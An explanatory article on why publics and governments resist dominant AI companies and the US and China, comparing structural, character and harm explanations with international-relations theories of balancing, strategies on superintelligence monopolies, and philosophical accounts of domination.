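# Public and governmental backlash against dominant AI developers and governments

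## What the backlash is and the main explanations for it

A few technology companies, most of them American, own most of the computing power behind advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the United States and China are far ahead of every other country in building AI systems. Governments and members of the public have begun to resist both the companies and the two states. A company or government is dominant when its AI capability, or its control over access to AI, far exceeds that of those who depend on it. Backlash is organised or widespread resistance to a dominant company or government. It includes hostile opinion, boycotts, regulation, rival projects and coalitions.

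Observers disagree about what causes the backlash. Some think people resent the power itself, whoever holds it. Others think people object to the aims and actions of the particular companies and governments that hold it. Still others attribute the backlash to harms such as lost jobs and higher electricity bills. Each explanation leads to different advice, and most events so far fit more than one.

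### How concentrated AI capability is

Computing capacity, or compute, is the easiest part of AI capability to count. It consists of the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Judith Dada's *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot* puts Europe's share at 5%.

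Private investment is even more concentrated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies in 2025, of which $285.9 billion, or 83%, went to the United States. China received $12.4 billion and the United Kingdom $5.9 billion. These figures understate China's effort because they omit state investment funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, though that is still less than US private investment in 2025 alone.

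Within the United States, very few companies own the hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, also come from only a few developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares the compute used by five of the largest, measured in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI.

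However, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the same five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at that date, with the rest going to smaller developers and to other uses such as ranking advertisements. The gap between the two leading states also depends on the measure. The United States has about seven times China's share of compute, but in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). The strongest actors also depend on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI.

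### Who resists, and how

Some of the resistance is local. Residents of Piaseczno, a town outside Warsaw, have held demonstrations against a planned data centre, the kind of building that houses AI computers (Spider's Web, *Widły na superinteligencję. Jak strach przed AI rodzi nowy populizm*, 2026). In November 2026, American voters sided with opponents of data-centre development in 40 of 41 local contests (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). But the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed approval or zoning rules.

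Legislators threaten investigation and regulation. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives a flood of subpoenas after the Democrats' victory in the same elections. The evidence of a backlash among workers is weaker. Truthout's *The Fight Against Big Tech’s AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms* urges workers and communities to take control of how companies develop and apply AI, but this is an activist's programme and provides little evidence of how many workers support it.

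Widespread resistance can also be shallow. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster whom Mills quotes, found that AI drove 1% of votes, the lowest figure for any issue. But when respondents were asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers.

Governments resist by other means. Many of them are middle powers, states with economic or diplomatic influence that cannot match the United States or China in AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes several of their projects. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, a venture that builds Japanese AI models for robots and factories. The European Union opened a tender in July 2026 for up to seven very large AI computing sites. China, which is itself dominant in AI but is also the main rival of the United States, launched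 a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization the same month with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined it and also signed Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. This is called hedging, which means keeping ties with rival powers, or building partial alternatives, to avoid depending on one power.

Some of this may not be backlash. A government may finance a national AI company because it wants jobs and tax revenue, with no grievance against anyone. The same state can also side with Washington on one matter and build an alternative to American suppliers on another. Japan, South Korea and the European Union have all signed Pax Silica, and Noetra plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. A state's motives therefore matter as much as its projects in judging whether it is part of a backlash.

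### Three explanations

The structural explanation holds that resentment depends on how much unchecked power an actor has over others, whoever the actor is. The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against concentrated power in technology, argued in 2025 that people should ask whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society, not whether ChatGPT is useful. Dada applies similar reasoning to states. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its models. She writes that the order might be withdrawn, "but the dependency it exposed remains".

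This rests on the idea of domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used. A tenant whose landlord could evict him tomorrow is dominated, even if the landlord is kind. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, made a similar point when he said, as Chatham House records, that there is "no such thing as happy vassalage". If he is right, customers would resent even a generous supplier of AI.

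According to the character explanation, people resent an actor for its motives, values, type of government and conduct. Some residents of Piaseczno told Spider's Web that bad people are behind AI development. Brookings expects some regulators and insurers to refuse a Chinese-made controller in a power grid or hospital at any price, but to accept a similar device from a country whose legal system they trust. Its report also describes growing suspicion of American trustworthiness and calls the present administration highly transactional. If the character explanation is right, that suspicion should ease under a different president.

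The harm explanation holds that people react to harm they suffer, whoever causes it. Some of the clearest support comes from an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. In the survey, 65% opposed building data centres in their communities. Asked to explain the opposition in their own words, people cited environmental damage in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%. They cited a broad distrust of AI and the industry in 13%.

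Costs therefore drew about four times as many mentions as distrust. But open answers are limited to the reasons people can readily put into words, and a resident who resents a company's power may still talk about water because a planning board can act on complaints about water. The distrust category is also ambiguous. One respondent in this category asked for better regulation and proof of safety before any massive deployment, which could reflect dislike of the companies or unease that nobody can stop them.

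Commentators also divide the explanations differently. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry Thinks It Has a PR Problem* argues that Americans can condemn the industry without doubting its good intentions, because they object to the future it describes, with insecure jobs and perhaps catastrophe. This extends the harm explanation to include expected harms as well as present ones. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns whom Mills also quotes, heard something closer to the structural explanation. He said the voters he met felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any specific thing AI had done.

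### Why power and character are hard to tell apart

Power may change how an actor behaves. A government can attach conditions to chips and models that others need, while a weak government with the same wishes has nothing to withhold. A draft letter from the US State Department, which Reuters reported in August 2026 and Brookings discusses, illustrates the problem. It says that joining Pax Silica is a commitment, and that recipients cannot combine it with membership in "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The letter's tone may reflect the character of the administration, or it may equally be the tone any government would take in that position. The letter alone is not enough to show which explanation is right.

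Power may also change how others perceive the behaviour. The draft never names China, and Brookings notes that its wording is broad enough to cover projects unrelated to Beijing, so a middle power has to wonder whether it may build anything of its own. If a small state with no chips to sell had circulated the same sentence, few recipients would have taken much notice. The example is weak evidence, since the draft is undated and Reuters could not determine whether the department would ever send it. But it shows why a list of an actor's offensive acts is poor evidence that character alone explains the backlash, because the actor's position may produce both the acts and the offence others take at them.

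Ruthless or ambitious actors may also be more likely to become dominant in the first place, in which case the powerful would be widely disliked even if nobody minded power itself.

Type of government is also hard to assign to one explanation, because it belongs partly to both. Courts and legislatures that can stop a government limit its power, so a democracy might draw less resentment than a dictatorship whether or not people approve of its values. Those checks protect citizens better than they protect foreigners, who depend on the country but cannot vote there.

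### Two comparisons that can separate them

What would help is to change one thing while the other stays put. One comparison gives the same power to a different actor, for example the same control over advanced chips in the hands of a democracy and of a dictatorship. The other takes a single actor and gives it more or less power, as when a company grows from a small competitor into the only supplier while its leaders and policies stay the same. The explanations lead to different expectations in each case:

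| Explanation | Same power, different actor | Same actor, more or less power |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Resentment stays about the same | Resentment rises and falls with the actor's power |
| Character | Resentment changes with motives, values, type of government and conduct | Resentment stays about the same while conduct does |
| Harm | Resentment stays about the same if the costs do | Resentment changes only as far as the costs change |

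The harm explanation makes both columns harder to interpret. If people resent two equally powerful companies equally, that counts against the character explanation, but it can't distinguish between the power and harm explanations unless the companies cause different amounts of harm. Similarly, a company that doubles in size usually builds more data centres and displaces more workers, so a rise in resentment could come from either its power or the harm it causes. A good test has to hold harm constant or at least measure it.

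The table also shows each explanation on its own, but they may well be true together. For example, people might ignore a company they dislike until it becomes strong enough to affect them. Resentment would then change in both comparisons, and the useful question would be how much of the change each cause explains.

AI offers no clean example of either comparison. The United States and China have different types of government, but their compute also differs about sevenfold, so a gap in how people regard them has at least two possible causes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are a closer match because their estimated compute overlaps, but DeepMind's parent company owns about a quarter of the world total. OpenAI looks promising for the second comparison because its compute grew about 17 times between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, but its products and its effects on other people also changed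 over that period.

States can also resent a dominant actor without resisting it. Brookings warns that Washington could respond to an independent middle-power effort by adding conditions to chip licences or by using security ties to discourage members. The states that depend most on American technology have the most to lose from such a response. Their silence may mean that they are content or that they find it too risky to object, and the structural explanation suggests that risk would account for much of it.

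### What the answer would change for a dominant actor

If character is the main cause, better behaviour should reduce the backlash. A company could keep its promises and stop misleading the public, and a government could treat its allies with more consideration. If costs are the main cause, the remedy is to lower them or compensate the people who bear them, for instance by paying for the extra electricity supply that a data centre needs. If the structural explanation is right and people resent the power itself, neither of these would do much, and only sharing or limiting that power should help.

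OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has himself given a structural explanation. At an event held by the news organisation Semafor, he said the industry had made a mistake by promoting cures and cheaper goods without addressing the fear that people would give up control of the future in exchange, according to Kiến Thức's *Sam Altman lý giải vì sao công chúng ngày càng ghét AI*. He called the fear well founded. Altman is an interested party and his opinion is not a measure of the public's, but if he is right, further benefits will not win people over as long as those who now make the decisions keep making them.

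Power-sharing between states would have to stop well short of equality. Chatham House concludes that most countries cannot achieve complete technological independence, although they can gain some control and leverage. Brookings recommends that middle powers seek enough capacity of their own, and enough freedom to switch suppliers, to keep dependence from turning into subordination. Dada proposes that European governments host American data centres in return for firm agreements on access to frontier models. Such arrangements would limit what Washington could do to its partners but would not end American leadership. If the structural explanation is right, the more binding they are, the more they should reduce resentment.

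Companies face a similar choice over regulation. Miller and colleagues describe how two networks of political fundraising groups fought each other in several American primary contests in 2026. Public First, which has ties to Anthropic, supports stricter rules for AI, while Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman helps fund, takes the industry's side. If character drives the backlash, a company might earn goodwill just by asking for rules, but under the structural explanation it would earn none until a legislature had passed rules that the company could not set aside.

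## Theories of why states resist the leading country

Long before AI became a concern, international relations scholars disagreed about what makes one state treat another as a danger. Some think superior strength is enough, while others think states also consider how near the stronger state is and what it seems to want.

### Balance of power

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known version of the structural explanation. His argument starts from the absence of any authority above states. A country under attack has no police to call, so it must rely on its own strength and whatever help other countries choose to give.

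Intentions are also uncertain. A friendly government may change its mind or fall, and nobody can compel its successor to stay friendly. Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, applies this to democracies too, citing Alexander Hamilton's remark that republics had fought almost as many wars as kings.

A cautious state therefore judges others mainly by what they could do. Even if the strongest state behaves with restraint, weaker ones will worry about its future behaviour, and Waltz considers unbalanced power a potential danger "whoever wields it". Weaker states respond by balancing, which means building up their own strength or forming alliances. Waltz also quotes Immanuel Kant, who thought that a powerful neighbour might injure a weaker country just by being more powerful, before doing anything, which is close to the idea of domination.

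Waltz also argued that a country facing no serious threat can behave badly, because little keeps its policy steady and it is free to be capricious. He thought this had happened to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed, and he cited a century of American interventions in Central America as evidence that a strong state shows little restraint when nobody can check it.

Waltz mentions the resistance to Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. All five were powerful, but they were also trying to dominate Europe, so these examples don't clearly show whether states resist a leading country because of its power or its character.

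Timing is another difficulty for the theory. When Waltz was writing in 2000, the United States had been without an equal for about nine years, and no coalition had formed against it. He argued that earlier great wars had left several great powers standing, whereas the end of the Cold War had left no state with both the means and the will to oppose the United States. He expected China, Japan or a more united Europe to restore the balance eventually, but said the theory could not predict when, which makes his forecast hard to prove wrong.

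Europe was also an awkward case. Waltz quotes a European diplomat who would accept American leadership but not that of another European country, and comments that a dominant power is better at a distance than next door. That explanation is sensible, but it relies on the dominant power's distance rather than its strength.

### Balance of threat

Stephen Walt, a former student of Waltz's, made distance part of the theory. In his balance-of-threat theory, states balance against the most threatening state, which may not be the most powerful one. He lists four components of threat:

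- aggregate power, meaning a state's total resources, such as its population, economy and technology
- proximity, because it is harder to use force far from home
- offensive capability, meaning the ability to threaten another state's sovereignty or territory at an acceptable cost
- perceived intentions, meaning how aggressive other states believe it to be.

Aggregate power and proximity are structural because they would be the same under any government. Offensive capability is mostly structural, but a government that buys bombers instead of fortifications has made a choice, and its neighbours may judge its character by that choice. Perceived intentions belong to the character explanation. A state with peaceful aims can still provoke resistance if others misjudge those aims.

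Walt thought intentions were likely to be especially important in the choice of allies, but said nobody can know in advance which component will matter most in a given case. This makes his theory more realistic than Waltz's but also harder to disprove, because a scholar can usually find a component that fits after the event.

Papageorgiou, Can and Vieira (2024), in *China as a Threat and Balancing Behavior*, applied the theory to China's emerging technologies between 2017 and 2023. They measured aggregate power by progress in AI, quantum computing and big data, using indicators such as patents and market share. They assessed offensive capability by looking at China's policy of military-civil fusion, which passes civilian technology to the armed forces. They assessed intentions by looking at covert operations, including cyberattacks, espionage and disinformation. They gave proximity little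 weight, because a cyberattack can come from anywhere.

Papageorgiou and colleagues looked for balancing by the United States and other Western countries. They counted diplomatic coordination, bans and export controls, and alignments that openly targeted China as balancing, and concluded that it was gradual and varied in intensity. They describe the study as a plausibility probe, which comes before a theory is properly tested.

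The study is weaker evidence for the character explanation than it appears. It did not assess the United States on the same four components, although the United States also spies on other countries and has military uses for AI. It also counted a state's acceptance of American recommendations against Chinese technology as balancing against China. But a government that bans a Chinese supplier because Washington asked it to may equally be bandwagoning, or siding with the stronger state. Only the government's reasons for the ban would show which it was doing.

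### The view from Germany and from Vietnam

Applying the four components to both AI leaders, from two different countries, shows where the theories part.

| Component | Seen from Germany | Seen from Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate power | The United States leads by a wide margin | The United States leads by a wide margin |
| Proximity | Both are far away | China shares a land border |
| Offensive capability | American forces are allied, but Washington can restrict access to AI | Chinese forces are within easy reach |
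| Perceived intentions | China is officially a rival and the United States an ally | Past wars with both, and a continuing territorial dispute with China |

Two countries can face the same aggregate power but differ in how close they are to it. Papageorgiou and colleagues are right that distance offers no protection against a cyberattack, and it doesn't protect against losing access to a foreign AI model either. However, AI can also improve ships, aircraft and drones, for which distance still matters because they have to travel. According to Waltz, China's military growth worried all its neighbours in 2000, and better Chinese AI would give them more cause for worry than it would give Germany.

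The United States and China both have offensive capability. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal describes how China speeds AI to its armed forces and notes that the American military used Anthropic's Claude model in its operations in Iran. Germany has little reason to fear an American attack, but the June 2026 order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models showed that it could lose access to American technology. This risk does not fit neatly into Walt's definition of a threat. Losing a model threatens a country's sovereignty only if its ministries, hospitals or armed forces rely on it.

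As for intentions, Germany's 2023 National Security Strategy calls China a "competitor and systemic rival". Vietnam fought the United States until 1973 and China in 1979, and it still disputes islands and waters with China.

If states resist whichever country has the most aggregate power, Germany and Vietnam should both resist the United States and welcome a stronger China as a counterweight. Balance-of-threat theory instead predicts that Vietnam will resist China and accept American chips and models to do so. Germany should also side with the United States, but it has less reason to. The United States has more compute than China, which gives Germany more reason to fear it, and both countries are far away, so Germany's alignment depends mostly on how it judges American intentions. A hostile turn in American policy should therefore affect Germany's alignment much more than Vietnam's, because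 Vietnam would still border China.

The theories would also predict different outcomes if China overtook the United States in compute. Both countries would change sides under balance of power, but under balance of threat they would lean even further away from China, as they were already leaning that way.

### How a leader can reduce resistance

If fear of the leader drives balancing, the leader may be able to reduce that fear. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) argues that a state that has just won a major war can dominate the others, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary advantage into an order that they accept. Weaker states fear domination and abandonment, so they will accept the order only if something protects them from both.

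Ikenberry's solution is strategic restraint. The leader joins institutions that, in his phrase, "limit the returns to power" by restricting how it can use that power. Weaker states join because the rules protect them. The leader gives up some immediate gains in exchange for a more durable position. Ikenberry compares this to a constitution, which lets the losers of an election accept defeat because the winners cannot use one victory to take everything.

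Ikenberry's argument combines the structural and character explanations. Weaker states worry about unchecked power, as the structural explanation holds. But Ikenberry argues that democracies are better able to bind themselves and so reassure others, so the type of government also matters. A dictatorship with the same lead would find it harder to convince weaker states that it would restrain itself.

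Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the United Nations, NATO and the Bretton Woods institutions, which managed international money and trade. Many scholars expected these arrangements to weaken when the Soviet threat disappeared. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998), he attributed their survival to binding institutions and American restraint.

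In *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), Randall Schweller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, praised Ikenberry's account of restraint but doubted that institutions effectively limit a dominant state. Breaking a promise damages a leading state's reputation and makes later cooperation harder, which may be enough to keep it to the rules in a minor trade dispute. But when the stakes are very high, which is when weaker states most need protection, the gain from breaking the promise can be much larger than this damage.

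Waltz makes a similar objection. He argues that powerful states create institutions, and that these survive in their original form only while they serve their creators' interests. His example is 1971, when the United States decided that the Bretton Woods system no longer suited it and President Nixon abandoned its central rules.

Ikenberry argues that a wider power gap between the leading state and weaker ones gives the weaker states more reason to want binding rules and gives the leader more to offer in exchange. But a wider gap also leaves the weaker states less able to punish a leader that breaks the rules, so they may be less able to rely on its promise to follow them.

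One remedy is for the leader to give up something it cannot easily take back. The United States could easily break a promise of access to an AI model on American servers. A partner with its own copy of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, could keep using the model after a dispute if it had enough chips. But it would still depend on the leader for the next model.

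Both theories can explain why states put up little resistance to the United States in the 1990s, so that period can't settle the dispute. Ikenberry credits American restraint, while Waltz points to the lack of any state able to resist. A better test would be a leader that abandoned the institutions restraining it but kept the same lead. Resistance should then rise if Ikenberry is right.

### When hedging or siding with the leader makes sense

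If a weaker state doubts the leader's promises, balancing against the leader makes sense when the state has useful strength or willing allies and resistance could still change the outcome. A small country with neither strength nor allies would be worse off for opposing the leader.

Some countries may do better by bandwagoning, which means aligning with the leading country instead of resisting it. They might hope for rewards, such as chips, investment or protection from a dangerous neighbour, or fear punishment if they refuse. These two motives can look identical from outside, so the number of partners a leading country has is weak evidence of how much they resent it.

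Hedging is a form of insurance, and it is worth buying when the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost. Suppose a country would lose 100 units if it lost access to the leader's AI, and a partial alternative would prevent 60 of them. If the alternative costs 5 units a year, it is worthwhile when the chance of losing access in a given year is more than 5 in 60, or about 8%.

Now suppose the leader punishes countries that build alternatives, raising the yearly cost of hedging to 15. Hedging would then be worthwhile only if the chance of losing access exceeded 25%. The threshold would also be 25% if the cost stayed at 5 but the leader's technology had advanced so far that the alternative could prevent only 20 units of the loss. In either case, a government might stop hedging even though it trusted the leader no more than before.

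Segal reports that the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to depend less on Washington and Beijing by gaining an advantage in some part of the AI supply chain, such as chips, energy or talent. He doubts this will work if frontier models continue to need enormous amounts of computing power and money. If AI also starts to improve itself rapidly, he thinks these middle powers may never catch up.

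AI might instead spread to many countries. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, written when AI systems could do only narrow tasks, compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which many countries could adopt for many purposes. If private companies produce most of the advances and militaries can use them with little change, leading countries will find it hard to keep their advantage. The article also recognized that they might keep it if only the richest countries could afford the computing power. If AI did spread widely, hedging would be easier, but the danger it protects against would also be smaller.

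Hedging also requires more than one possible partner. Ikenberry describes East Asia as moving from a loose American hegemony towards a balance of power as China rises. Countries there can play the two powers off against each other as long as neither insists on exclusive loyalty. Vietnam, for example, could buy American chips and keep trading with China, even though balance-of-threat theory predicts that it will lean towards the United States on security.

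### Why rivals might not tolerate a monopoly on superintelligence

The balance-of-power argument becomes much more alarming if AI could give one country a permanent lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, examines this possibility. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its argument starts where Waltz's does, with states that have no central authority to protect them and must look after their own security.

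If only one state had superintelligence, it could speed up all its later military research, perhaps enough to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. It could then decide its rivals' fate. If it lost control of the AI instead, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whether or not the state keeps control of the AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals would threaten to sabotage any attempt at a monopoly, and that this threat would deter states from trying. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and claim that the AI superpowers are already in it.

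This structural argument would apply to a leading democracy with good intentions as much as to a dictatorship, because rivals could not count on those intentions lasting. It applies mainly to rivals strong enough to make a credible threat. Germany or Vietnam might fear a monopoly just as much, but they would probably have to hedge or join another country's coalition.

Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and the Soviet Union and China both became nuclear powers. States clearly think about preventing a rival's breakthrough, but these cases suggest that they may decide to live with it.

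Critics question whether the first country to build very powerful AI could dominate the rest. The debate usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the best humans in every cognitive field. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that winning the race would make complete domination possible. If it would not, they argue, losing would be much less frightening, because the other countries might catch up and could resist the winner together in the meantime.

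James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, makes a military version of this objection in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that even a country with a huge AI advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker would have to destroy nearly all the rival's weapons at once, without being able to rehearse in the real world, while the defender used decoys and moved its weapons unpredictably. If he is right, the largest powers have less to fear from a monopoly than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose. His argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons, such as Germany and Vietnam, which would have to rely on another country's.

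Leaders might still act on a mistaken fear. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whatever its real capabilities. A government that wrongly expected a rival to disarm it could attack first. The attack might start a wider war, and might only delay the rival's project.

Deterrence could also fail because each side races to protect itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

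They reject this picture because it leaves out the risks of racing, such as losing control of the AI, and because one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to race. They argue that cooperation, and perhaps careful deterrence, would serve even the probable winner better. But they also note that preventive war is more plausible when a country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. This is the same commitment problem Ikenberry describes, but with a much larger power gap.

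### A temporary coalition

*AGI and World Government* (2026), from Forethought, an organisation that researches the transition to advanced AI, proposes a way to make such a promise. The paper considers what would happen if AI began to improve itself very quickly. The first project to build AGI might gain so large a lead that it became a world government in practice, whether or not anyone had planned it.

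Forethought argues that this possibility strengthens the case for a project run by a coalition of democratic governments, because if one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. The coalition would be temporary, and its members would make a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Voting weights would differ by country and stay fixed. With one vote per country, about 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States, which would make American participation unlikely. Fixed weights would stop a country from gaining power by rapidly increasing its population, possibly by adding digital citizens.

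Under Forethought's proposal, countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits from AGI and credible assurances about their sovereignty. Forethought's reason, which is close to Hendrycks and colleagues' argument, is that outsiders who expected a world government might steal the technology, neglect safety to catch up, or attack.

Forethought describes the proposal as work in progress and its conclusions as weakly held. It claims only that the danger of an accidental world government makes these features more desirable.

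The coalition proposal's weakest point is its assurance to outsiders. Forethought acknowledges that other countries could restrain a single government's project by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. A coalition would be harder to restrain because it would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain. Its members would check one another, but outsiders would have fewer ways to make it keep its promises. A coalition with a decisive lead could also vote to extend its term past the end date.

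Germany would probably be inside such a coalition, with a vote and some control over how the project used its power. Vietnam, a one-party state, would probably be outside and would have to trust the assurances. It might accept them if the alternative was dependence on China, but according to the structural explanation, it would still resent the coalition.

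## Theories of why people resent the powerful

If a country resented a coalition that was keeping its promises, it would be resenting power that the coalition had not used against it. Philosophers disagree about whether that is reasonable. Psychologists and anthropologists have studied whether people actually feel this way, and why they accept some powerful actors and turn on others.

### The kindly master

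The philosopher Philip Pettit has done much to revive the Roman idea of domination. He told Yascha Mounk in *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free* that the Romans illustrated it with a slave whose master is gentle and easily fooled. The slave does more or less what he likes, but he is still unfree because he can do it only while his master lets him.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that interference includes removing one of a person's options, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving the person about it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. An AI company could interfere in all these ways. For example, it could withdraw a model that a business depends on, raise the price for certain users, or train the model to give slanted answers. Under Pettit's definition, its customers have grounds for complaint even before it interferes.

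Pettit considers domination most serious when it affects basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house or making contracts. In his view, people need only enough protection to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which he calls the eyeball test. Someone who can switch chatbots in five minutes has little to fear from the company that runs one, but a person whose employer, bank and doctor all rely on the same model might have more.

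The American colonists had a grievance of this kind. When the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act in 1766, it also declared that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. Pettit told Mounk that this declaration became one of the colonists' great complaints, even though the tax was gone. Dada made a similar point about the US government's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

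Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, applies the same reasoning to whole peoples, which other states or multinational corporations can dominate. He imagines a colonial government that protects its subjects well, but only out of good will. Nothing would stop it from treating them badly if that changed. *The Domination of States* (2016) summarises his view that dominating a state also means dominating its citizens. A dominant actor therefore can't remove the grievance by behaving well, because others would still depend on its good will.

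### Whether unused power does any wrong

The main objection is that an actor that never misuses its power has wronged nobody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination*, the feminist philosopher Marilyn Friedman developed this objection by arguing that if the ability to interfere were enough for domination, nearly everyone would dominate somebody. A strong person could overpower a weak one, a persuasive person could talk a gullible one out of his savings, and a nurse could throw a patient down the stairs. Friedman would count only actual or attempted interference as domination.

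One reply is that the nurse cannot interfere at will if she would lose her job and go to prison for it, because what matters is what people can do without being punished. This reply works for the nurse, but it may not work for an AI supplier. An American customer can take an American company to court, but a foreign government that loses access because of an order from Washington may have no court that can help.

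Another philosopher, Niko Kolodny, objects that a person who fears unused power is worrying about an imaginary world in which someone treats him badly. He adds that any group could in theory join together against anyone, so domination would be impossible to escape. Pettit replies that people should worry about strangers forming a gang only to the extent that it is likely. A master, he argues, already has power over the slave, which gives the slave a further reason for concern however unlikely the master is to use it.

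The disagreement is about whether being at someone's mercy is bad in itself. If it is bad only because it may lead to harm, people have little reason to resent a powerful actor with a long record of restraint. Pettit has a good answer to the worry about imaginary gangs, but his argument will not persuade someone who cares only about the likelihood of harm.

The political scientist Ian Shapiro gives an example that is harder for Pettit's theory to explain. A playground bully could beat up any smaller child, but everyone knows he attacks only black children. Although he has the same power over all of them, the black children have more reason to fear him. Similarly, Britain and China both want American chips, but the American government has aimed its chip restrictions mainly at China. A theory based only on that government's power over chips would not account for the difference.

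Other writers attribute resentment to both power and conduct. Thomas Wartenberg argues that a single use of power can change a relationship for a long time. An employee who has seen the boss fire colleagues will do as he is told, even if the boss has never threatened him. By this reasoning, governments that still have access to a model could feel dominated after another government loses it. Melvin Rogers gives more weight to character. He points out that nineteenth-century black American writers wanted white Americans to change their attitudes as well as their laws, because legal limits on power would not end contempt.

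These arguments concern whether people have good reason to resent an actor, and people may have good reason without feeling resentment. Pettit accepts that someone can be dominated without knowing it.

### How position shapes perceived character

An actor's position affects what others think of its character, according to a theory that Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy and colleagues proposed in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002). In this theory, people judge any group by its warmth, which is whether it means them well or ill, and its competence, which is whether it can act on its intentions.

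According to this stereotype content model, people answer both questions largely from the group's position in society. They assume that a group with high status is competent and that a group competing with them is cold. A high-status group that competes with them therefore seems competent but cold, and they typically envy it. Fiske's American respondents saw rich people, Jewish people and Asian people this way. These stereotypes cover millions of people the respondents had never met, so they can hardly be fair judgements of how those people behave.

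Cuddy, Fiske and Peter Glick added in 2007 that people often cooperate with groups they envy, because these groups have something to offer, but may turn on them when social order breaks down. If this also applies to companies, someone could use ChatGPT every day while still resenting OpenAI, and a company could mistake regular use of its products for approval.

Across many countries, perceived status strongly predicts perceived competence, but competition only moderately predicts perceived coldness. The link between competition and coldness matters more for resentment. Competition also depends partly on what an actor chooses to do. A company that sells illustrators a drawing tool competes with them less than an equally large company that sells their clients a replacement for them.

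People seem to judge companies in similar terms. Nicolas Kervyn, Fiske and Chris Malone found in 2012 that Americans admired Coca-Cola and Johnson & Johnson but tended to envy Porsche and Rolex. Coca-Cola is very large, so size alone does not make a company seem cold. But it has little power over its customers, who can buy other drinks.

Image theory, which political psychologists such as Richard Herrmann developed, makes similar predictions about countries. It says that people form an image of another country from its relative power, its relative status and whether its goals are compatible with their own. The image then helps them justify what they already want to do about it. Four of the standard images are:

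| Image | Goals | Power | Status | Response it justifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | Compatible | Equal | Equal | Cooperation |
| Enemy | Incompatible | Equal | Equal | Containment or attack |
| Barbarian | Incompatible | Stronger | Lower | Self-protection |
| Imperialist | Incompatible | Stronger | Higher | Resentment and resistance |

People who see another country as imperialist expect it to be arrogant, controlling and exploitative, and interpret its actions accordingly. If the United States offered free AI tutors to a poorer country's schools, a government that thought the two countries' goals were compatible might see the offer as generous, while one that did not might see it as an attempt to make its children dependent on American companies.

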